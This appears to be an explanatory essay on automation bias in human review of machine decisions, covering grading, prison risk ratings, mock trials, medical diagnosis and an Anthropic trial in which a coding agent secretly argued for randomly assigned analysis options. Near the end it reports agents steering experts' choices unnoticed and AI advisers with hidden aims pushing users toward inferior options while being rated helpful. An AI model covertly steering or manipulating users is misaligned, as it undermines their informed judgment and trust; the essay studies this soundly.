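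A larger difference between machine and human advice appeared among teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. Teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI, and measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

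| Proposed grade | Distance if from a colleague | Distance if from AI | Estimated effect of AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger when the proposed grade was too harsh, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, subject and county. Without this adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. They found no significant effect when the proposed grade was too lenient, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two cases.

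Seeing a proposed grade seemed to affect teachers more than whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though the answers were already marked for them. Some may have weighted the answers differently, and no group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from seeing the 5, but replacing the AI with a human colleague would clearly not have eliminated it.

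The explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as a more able grader, but also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grade, so they may have partly been justifying a decision they had already made. The effect was largest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences may be due to chance. An election office therefore could not assume that assigning its most tech-minded staff to review software would improve checking.

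A wrong flag is like the harsh grade in that letting it stand harms the person concerned. The comparison is loose because the teachers judged one invented case with nothing at stake, while election workers handle thousands of real ones. Each teacher also saw only a wrong grade, so the experiment can't measure how often teachers override correct ones.

In interviews for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, most officials who deal directly with the public said they combined algorithmic tools with their own judgment. Some said they ignored the tools, and few said they deferred to them. But someone who defers without noticing would not report it in an interview. The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet those shown a harsh AI grade still corrected less of it.

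### Measuring the reviewers

No jurisdiction appears to publish a catch rate or a false override rate for the people who review its ballots or flagged voters. Offices count how many signatures they reject and how many voters cure their ballots. These counts give a minimum number of wrongly rejected voters but almost no information about wrongly accepted signatures.

Clark County could fill the gap by seeding errors into its reviewers' work. They compare signatures on a screen, so the county could add test images without touching a real ballot. Pairing two signatures from the same voter's file would test for false rejections. To test for missed forgeries, the county would need imitations, including some by relatives who have seen the real signature, because a stranger's ordinary signature would be too easy to spot. At the 2020 volume, one imitation per thousand reviews would give about 320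 tests, enough to estimate the county's catch rate to within five or six percentage points but too few to judge individual workers.

The county could also mix a random sample of the signatures that the software accepted into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which ones they were. This would test the software more fairly than an audit in which reviewers know that it accepted every signature in the sample. If reviewers rejected these signatures more often in the queue than in the open audit, that would suggest that knowing the software's verdict affects their judgment.

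Voter-roll checks need different records. For each flag, an office would have to record the official's first decision, the evidence they consulted, and whether the voter turned out to be a citizen. It would also have to recheck a random sample of the people officials cleared, because a noncitizen cleared by mistake has no reason to complain. The office should recheck some cancelled registrations too, since a citizen removed by mistake might not complain before the next election.

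## Whether reviewers should judge before they see the machine's answer

Clark County's signature reviewers know before they start that the software did not accept the signature on their screen. Prison staff in Catalonia also see a machine's rating before they make their own judgment. Their system, RisCanvi, estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter what they find, and a statistical formula rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 staff members called validators then decide whether to accept the rating. The rating informs decisions about leave, transfers and parole.

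Validators rarely disagree with the algorithm's rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a disagreement rate of 3.2%, and a Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that validators match the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. The paper compares this with the algorithm's record, in which only 18% of the people it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The validators look like a clear case of automation bias, because they almost never correct a tool whose high-risk ratings are wrong about four times out of five.

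But the 18% covers people with a moderate rating as well as those with a high one. It is the share of both groups combined who returned to prison for a violent offence within three to four years. *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* (Martínez Garay, 2016) reports the figure from a reanalysis of official data on 648 people released in 2010.

| RisCanvi rating | People | Violent reoffenders | Share |
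|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 171 | 20 | 11.7% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 10.8% |

A high rating means that someone is riskier than most prisoners, and the high group did reoffend nearly six times as often as the low group. If every high or moderate rating is read as a prediction of violence, the ratings produced 263 wrong predictions. Officials could have reduced that number to 70 by changing all those ratings to "low", but the ratings would no longer have distinguished dangerous prisoners from anyone else.

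Misreading can also make the tool look better than it is. The official report praised a success rate of 77%, which is the share of the 70 reoffenders whom RisCanvi had rated high or moderate. Martínez Garay warned that readers would mistake this for the share of people rated high or moderate who went on to reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch's article makes that mistake. An official who made the same mistake would think they had good reason not to change the ratings.

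Validators may also agree with the ratings for sound reasons. More than half of the people in the 2010 data had a low rating, and 95% of them did not return for a violent offence. Staff supply the formula's inputs, so its output partly reflects their own assessment. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. But a second person has to approve any change to a rating, according to Agudo and colleagues, and this could keep overrides rare whatever the validators thought.

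A low override rate is consistent with all of these explanations. Choosing between them would require comparing prisoners whose ratings officials changed with similar prisoners whose ratings they left alone. Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas audited RisCanvi, said that nobody measures how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

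The errors that validators need to catch have probably changed as well. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit using data on people released in 2015, found that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to 28% of those who later committed a violent offence and 10% of those who did not. In the 2010 data, the shares were 49% and 17%. The samples differ, but the newer tool seems to overestimate risk less often and miss more of the people who reoffend. The Catalan government planned another update for 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

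### Mock trials with a wrong answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing the machine's answer, using cases with a known correct answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict, though two were less clear than the rest. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

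One group, working in the same order as RisCanvi's validators, saw the AI's rating, pressed a button to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. Everyone chose a low, medium or high probability of guilt. The results for the third case, where the AI was wrong, were as follows.

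| Group | Own judgment correct | Correct with the AI's rating on screen | Accepted the wrong rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Saw the AI first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

People who judged the case before seeing the wrong rating were correct much more often than people who had already seen it. But they lost most of this advantage once they saw the rating. Their final accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the other group, and the difference was not significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had first judged the case correctly must have changed their answer.

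Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 rejected it but chose "medium", which was also wrong. If the witnesses suggest innocence and the AI reports a high probability of guilt, anchoring can make a medium rating feel like a fair compromise. An organisation that treated every override as a correction would have counted 125 corrections in this case, although only 58 participants gave the right answer.

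Choosing "medium" may be reasonable, since the participants did not know how accurate the AI was and it had agreed with the witnesses twice. Someone who learns that an apparently competent adviser disagrees has some reason to become less sure. A third of those who judged first missed the correct answer before seeing the AI's rating, so the AI's influence cannot explain every wrong "medium". The clearest sign of that influence is that the people who judged first did worse on the same case after seeing the rating.

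Seeing the AI's rating first helped when the rating was right. In the first two cases, 63.2% of the people who saw the rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Anchoring on a machine's answer improves a judgment as readily as it spoils one, so the better order depends partly on how often the machine is wrong.

The second experiment measured this more finely by asking participants for their own judgment on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100. The 260 participants were Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. They judged nine cases in which all the witness statements were clear, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases.

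| AI's rating | Witnesses point to | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Wrong | Guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Right | Innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Right | Guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

A wrong rating pulled people about ten points away from the verdict that the witnesses supported, while a correct rating probably moved them about three points toward it. Neither of the two small differences behind the second estimate was significant by itself, but the test that combines them was (p = .022). Agudo and colleagues found no significant benefit from correct ratings, and their conclusion that correct support is less useful than it seems goes a little too far.

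On these averages, an AI that is wrong in a share e of cases improves the judgments of people who see it first if

2.75(1 − e) > 9.55e

which holds when e is below about 22%. The AI in the experiment was wrong a third of the time and did more harm than good. A real system with an error rate of 5% might do the opposite. The threshold is rough, and it would probably be higher for difficult cases, because the witness statements here were so clear that a correct rating had little left to add.

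Judging first again did not make final answers noticeably more accurate. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of people who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who had not. About a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted at least one wrong rating.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results don't transfer directly to prison officials. Expertise seems to help only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

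### Judging first as a remedy

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, intuitive reasoning and makes people work through the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion followed it less often and did better than those who saw it first, though it still influenced them. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people made predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Those who predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's forecast were more accurate than those who saw the forecast first or not at all.

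A recent medical trial was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (18 were students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw an AI's recommendation before each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

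All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy, so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the accompanying picture also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The initial answers of those who judged first did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so the drop in their final accuracy came from changing correct answers. Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block the physicians who did so finished with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

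The result in the last block does not prove that judging first does harm, because scores varied widely between physicians and a rough test of the 12.5-point difference gives p ≈ .09. The result does make a large benefit in that block unlikely. Using a machine that is always wrong is also an odd test, since a physician who noticed could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

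Without prompting, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their diagnoses fell before their trust in the system did.

Physicians who believed the figure had good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 22.4% of cases, made up of 19.2% where only the AI is right and 3.2% where only she is. The AI would then be right in six out of seven disagreements, so she should usually change her answer. Being forced to think first does not change this, because it does not change her belief about the AI.

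The number of disagreements should have alerted her. She would expect to disagree with a working AI in about two of every ten cases, but in the last block she would have had eight disagreements. A person listening to one heart after another may not keep count, but software can if it records her answer before showing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a malfunction because they can watch many cases at once. Judging first could therefore provide useful data even where it fails to protect the physician's final answer.

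### Warnings, and errors that outlast the machine

A count of disagreements is informative only if the first answers are independent of the machine. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes after it has been switched off. In three experiments, participants acted as doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The first 60 pictures came with an AI's recommendation and the last 25 did not. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours, such as 60% dark and 40% light.

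The experiments also tested warnings. In the first, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but had no AI. The table gives the share of errors on pictures with the colour mix that the AI got wrong.

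| Experiment | Information given | AI | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | Yes | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | Yes | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | Yes | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | Yes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | Yes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning | No | 4% | 6% |

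The damage the AI did is clearest in the third experiment. People who worked alone misjudged 4% of these pictures, and those who worked with an unannounced faulty AI misjudged 35%. After the AI was gone, the second group made four times as many errors as the first. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake when they sorted new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where no answer was correct.

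In the third experiment, 81% of participants who had used the AI without a warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. But a reviewer can know how often a machine is wrong without knowing which answers to reject. The AI was consistent about one kind of picture, so people may have used its answers to correct their own sense of what a 60% majority looks like.

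The evidence on warnings is mixed. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing an AI's errors is better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two groups that received a figure did not differ significantly from each other. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the AI phase, between the people who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing.

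The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped afterwards, because the warned group was no longer significantly worse than the group without AI, while the unwarned group was. As with the dating experiments, this does not show that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other. Comparing them directly gives p ≈ .05 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Across both experiments, it seems likely that a warning reduces the errors people carry over after using the AI, perhaps by ten percentage points, but how much it helps while they are using it is uncertain.

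The warnings did no visible harm here, since participants remained almost perfect on most of the pictures that the AI classified correctly. But the task was so easy that they hardly needed the AI's help, and Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people trusted a fair model less after reading a warning that it was biased.

People can keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it, which also weakens the case for judging first. A prison official who rates a prisoner before seeing the algorithm's score has usually seen hundreds of its scores for other prisoners. If the algorithm consistently overrates young men, the official may have learned to do the same, and the two will agree because they share the error. The experiments lasted only about 15 minutes and did not test how long the effect persists. An organisation could find out by giving the same cases to experienced users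 of the system and to equally qualified people who have never used it.

### Explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two broad groups. The first, which includes cognitive forcing, encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves. The second tries to help them understand the machine better by explaining its answers or indicating how certain it is. An explanation might let a reviewer spot bad reasoning, or it might just make a wrong answer more convincing.

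In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of an AI's predictions, some intended to be more persuasive than others. The explanations did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of people's decisions or the calibration of their confidence. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis of human-AI teams that also found no significant effect of explanations on performance.

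In terms of the two rates that determine whether review pays, explanations of this kind lower both the catch rate and the false override rate. If both fall by the same amount, d, the share of cases still wrong after review changes by

ed − (1 − e)d = −(1 − 2e)d

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, explanations could reduce an organisation's overall errors even though they make reviewers worse at catching the machine's mistakes. The improvement would come from reviewers overriding the machine less often, so the organisation could reduce errors further by removing the reviewers altogether.

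Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how well people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel. A physician can check a spot marked on a scan by looking at it, but a written argument for a diagnosis gives her less to check, especially if it omits contrary evidence.

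### The machine as second opinion

Agudo and colleagues propose a larger change, in which a person would decide each case without the machine, and the machine would then give a second opinion and point out possible human errors. If the two disagreed, a third party, such as an outside auditor or a committee, would make the final decision. The first reviewer would not have to choose between their own answer and the machine's, the step where judging first failed in the experiments.

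Medical studies give some support for each part of the proposal. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when an AI helped them. But people don't always listen to a correct second opinion. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without help, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing in 20.6% of cases. The AI had flagged every severe case, yet misdiagnoses fell only slightly when they could see its results. A third party might have settled more of those cases correctly.

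How much work the proposal adds depends on how often the person and the machine disagree. Suppose both answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases, and the person is wrong in 100 and the machine in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about five cases, and nobody will notice those errors because the answers match. They will disagree in about 140 cases, and the machine will be right in 95 of those.

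| Arrangement | Cases decided by a person | Cases for a third party | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both, third party right in 80% of disputes | 1,000 | 140 | 33 |
| Both, third party always sides with the machine | 1,000 | 140 | 50 |

For an organisation that already pays people to decide every case, the scheme removes two-thirds of the errors with 140 extra reviews. An organisation that would otherwise rely on the machine has to pay for 1,140 human judgments to remove 17 errors. The third party also has to be right in more than 68% of disputes to improve on the machine, because the machine is already right in 68% of them.

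The scheme works less well if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If both were wrong in 25 cases instead of five, only 100 disputes would reach the third party, and the scheme would leave 45 errors, barely fewer than the machine alone. This can happen because some cases are hard for everyone, and because people who have worked with a machine for years may have learned to make the same errors. Fewer disputes would make the scheme cheaper, but could also mean that it was catching fewer errors.

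The third party can also be swayed by the machine's answer. Hiding which of the two answers is the machine's could help, since the Greek teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. Even then, the arrangement suits only decisions where one answer can be shown to be better than the other, which rules out much professional work.

Under RisCanvi, some disagreements already go to another person, because officials need approval to change a rating. But officials see the rating first and can avoid the extra scrutiny by accepting it. Under the proposal, they would commit to a judgment before seeing the rating, and any disagreement would go to the third party whether or not they wanted to defend their view. A prison service that could not do this for every prisoner could do it for a random sample. It would learn how often its officials disagree with the algorithm when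 they haven't seen its answer, which the 3.2% figure does not measure.

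## A trial of professional analysts working with an AI agent

Many choices in professional work have no single right answer. An economist evaluating a training scheme, for example, has to decide which people to compare the trainees with, and competent economists choose differently. Researchers therefore can't measure an AI agent's influence on such choices by counting the errors its user accepts.

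Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026) by assigning the agent's opinions at random. Their participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, to analyse data from a fictitious farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its members, and each analyst had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or closing it.

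Participants had to make four choices about the analysis before making a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
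| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |

For each participant, five coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option but to stay honest. It could not falsify data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

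### How a defensible choice can decide the result

The cooperative's board wanted to keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Whether the service meets that threshold can depend on how productivity is measured. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the advice leads farmers to buy more fertiliser, which raises their yields by 5% and their operating costs by 3%. The service passes if the board measures yield per hectare, but fails if it measures yield per unit of cost, which rises by only 1.9% (1.05 divided by 1.03 is 1.019). Yield per hectare makes sense for a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per unit of cost for one that is short of money.

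The weighting can have the same effect. Suppose large farms gain 2% from the advice and small farms gain 6%, and that large farms make up a fifth of the members but grow four-fifths of the crop.

weighted by production: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

every farm equally: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

The comparison method matters because farmers chose whether to enrol. If the enrolled farms were 4% more productive than the others before the service began and are 6% more productive now, the difference-in-differences estimate of the service's effect is about two percentage points. An estimate based on current levels could be as high as six, depending on how well the analyst can adjust for whatever made those farms more productive to begin with. Each method relies on an assumption that the data cannot fully test. Difference-in-differences requires that both groups would have changed at the same pace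 without the service, and comparing current levels requires that the adjustment leave out nothing important.

### What the coin flips changed

Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate for individual choices ranged from 81% to 92%, according to RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026). Herdağdelen and colleagues filed a public analysis plan that listed four quantities to estimate.

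| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical choices | 72 | < .001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | .069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 | .110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 | < .001 |

The 72 points and the 86% describe the same finding. Participants chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 points. If the agent's support never led anyone to reject an option they would otherwise have chosen, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the remaining 28%, participants would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and the agent agreed with them half the time by chance.

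Fifty people is a small sample, but the result is large enough that the sample size doesn't put it in doubt. Even if each participant's four choices were so similar that they counted as one observation, the margin of error on the 86% would be about ten percentage points.

The direct effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. A p value of .069 implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points, or a wider one if the test was one-tailed. The effect should also be smaller at this stage, because participants already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left the agent less to argue about. The agent had already influenced that estimate, however. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's leans on the four choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The difference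 amounts to about ten people, so it needs confirming in a larger sample, but it is consistent with participants basing their recommendations on whether the estimate met the threshold. A reviewer who looked for the agent's influence only in the final recommendation would have missed most of it.

The 23-point effect concerns the only step that had something close to a correct answer. The board had set a threshold, so a participant whose estimate fell clearly below it had evidence against extending the service. Recommending the extension anyway because the agent favoured it would be automation bias in the ordinary sense. The trial was too small to show whether this happened more often than chance would explain.

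The agent had a clearer effect on participants who had already taken a position. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. These figures probably rest on few cases, because according to KIberblick, the agent stated its view before the participant took a side on 77% of the decisions. Participants could therefore have taken a side first on at most about 46 of the 200 analytical choices, and the agent would have disagreed on roughly half of those. The 53-point effect could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Even so, having a view beforehand was weak protection, much as it was in the experiments where people judged a case before seeing the machine's answer.

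### Whether following the agent was a mistake

By the usual definitions, most participants made no mistake. Researchers measure over-reliance by how often people accept wrong advice, as Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, and this agent's advice on the four choices was never wrong. Following it was not automation bias either, because the evidence did not favour the other option. An analyst with no strong view who accepts a capable colleague's suggestion saves time and produces an analysis that other experts would accept.

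Analysts working alone might also have chosen somewhat arbitrarily. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 73 teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so the answer a client received would have depended partly on which team the client hired. A single client is therefore not obviously worse off when an agent's random choice replaces an analyst's habitual one.

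But two defensible options are not always interchangeable. Whether to count yield per hectare or per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative is short of, which the board knows better than the analyst or the agent. An analyst who recognised this could have asked the board or reported both results. The more serious failing was not noticing that there was a choice, and then presenting the recommendation as if the data had settled it. KIberblick reports that participants neither stated a view nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions.

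Switching sides can also be reasonable, but each participant heard arguments for a randomly chosen side, as with the slanted writing assistants. KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

The trial cannot show how many participants the agent convinced. Some may have come to believe that yield per hectare was the better measure. Others may have had no opinion and gone along because the agent was about to write the code anyway and arguing would have taken time. Both groups would have made the same choices in the trial, but convinced analysts would take the preference into later work, while the others might choose differently the following week. Asking the same people to advise a second cooperative without an agent would help to separate the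 two groups.

The trial also can't show how much of the influence came from the adviser being an AI, because none of the 50 analysts had a human colleague making the same arguments. KIberblick attributes the pattern to anchoring. If that is right, a confident colleague who spoke first on most decisions might have influenced the analysts nearly as much.

### What the analysts gave as their reasons

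After the task, participants explained their choices without access to the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 77% figure probably overstates how much participants borrowed from the agent. The case for measuring yield per hectare is well known, and an analyst who chose that measure without the agent might defend it in similar terms. The near-verbatim passages are better evidence of borrowing, since people seldom write the same sentence independently. Participants who didn't mention the agent had not necessarily forgotten it or been dishonest. When asked to justify a choice, most people give the reasons for it rather than describe how they came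 to make it.

The omission still makes such explanations useless for detecting influence, because a reader would find sound reasons, correctly stated, from a qualified analyst. The analysts' own impressions did not reveal it either. According to RedUSERS, people who felt that the recommendation was their own were influenced as much as those who did not. KIberblick reports that those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Nobody suspected that the agent's position had been assigned.

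Professionals misjudged the reasons for their own judgments before AI agents existed. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

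Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Rules that require reviewers to write down their reasons have the same limitation. Most of these analysts could easily have complied, because the agent had given them good reasons along with the choice.

Users' satisfaction is an equally poor guide to an AI's influence when some options are worse than others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases or emotional difficulties. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. AI advisers with a hidden aim to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage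 points on purchases and 20 on emotional problems. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. Claude Code in Anthropic's trial had no such aim and argued honestly, so the two effects are not comparable in size, but in neither experiment could one tell from users' impressions how the AI had influenced them.

### Expertise, and the analysts who worked without AI

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far participants followed the agent, according to IT之家. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

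Expertise seems to help when an analysis can be invalid. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result. In Anthropic's trial both options were valid, so an expert looking for flaws in the agent's suggestion would have found none. Even when there are flaws to find, skilled people can still miss them. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool.

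The trial also produced some evidence in the agent's favour. RedUSERS reports that 11 of the 61 people recruited chose not to use it. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of their analyses (about six of 11), compared with 6% of the analyses done with the agent (about three of 50), a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

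A bigger concern than chance is that these 11 people chose to work without the agent. Analysts who turn down a coding agent may be less comfortable with the software, less practised at programming or less interested in the task, and any of these could lead to more errors and slower work. Anthropic acknowledges that the groups are not comparable. A real benefit is still plausible, since an agent that codes well will avoid many of the mistakes that people make under time pressure. If even half of the difference came from the agent, most clients would be better off with an analyst who used it. They would get fewer outright errors, but the agent would also have influenced the analyst's choices more than the clients had been told.

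### Late registration and a company studying its own product

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration normally prevents researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis with the most striking result. Late registration weakens that protection, but it can't explain the main finding. Even if the first 17 people had followed the agent on every choice, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79% of the time to bring the overall figure to 86%. Late registration matters more for weaker results, such as the 17-point result for the recommendation, which the researchers reported as not significant.

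Anthropic makes the agent used in the trial, and its staff and fellows wrote the paper. The company has mixed interests in the results, because a finding that its product quietly settles experts' decisions invites regulation but also advertises how persuasive the product is. The result most favourable to the company, the drop in serious errors, comes from the study's weakest comparison. Outside researchers could repeat the trial with several companies' agents, and randomly assigning some participants to work without AI would settle whether using an agent reduces serious errors.

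The bigger doubt is whether the effect would be as large in ordinary use. This agent had instructions to take a side, and the participants worked on one task with synthetic data and an invented client. An agent without such instructions might mention both options, or drop its suggestion at the first objection. It might also choose an option and write the code without comment, so the user would have no argument to assess and might never learn there was a choice.

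### Many teams, one model

The trial assigned the agents' leans by coin flip, which spread their influence evenly over both options, but ordinary agents' leans are not assigned this way. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Analysts who used it on this task would therefore mostly get the same advice.

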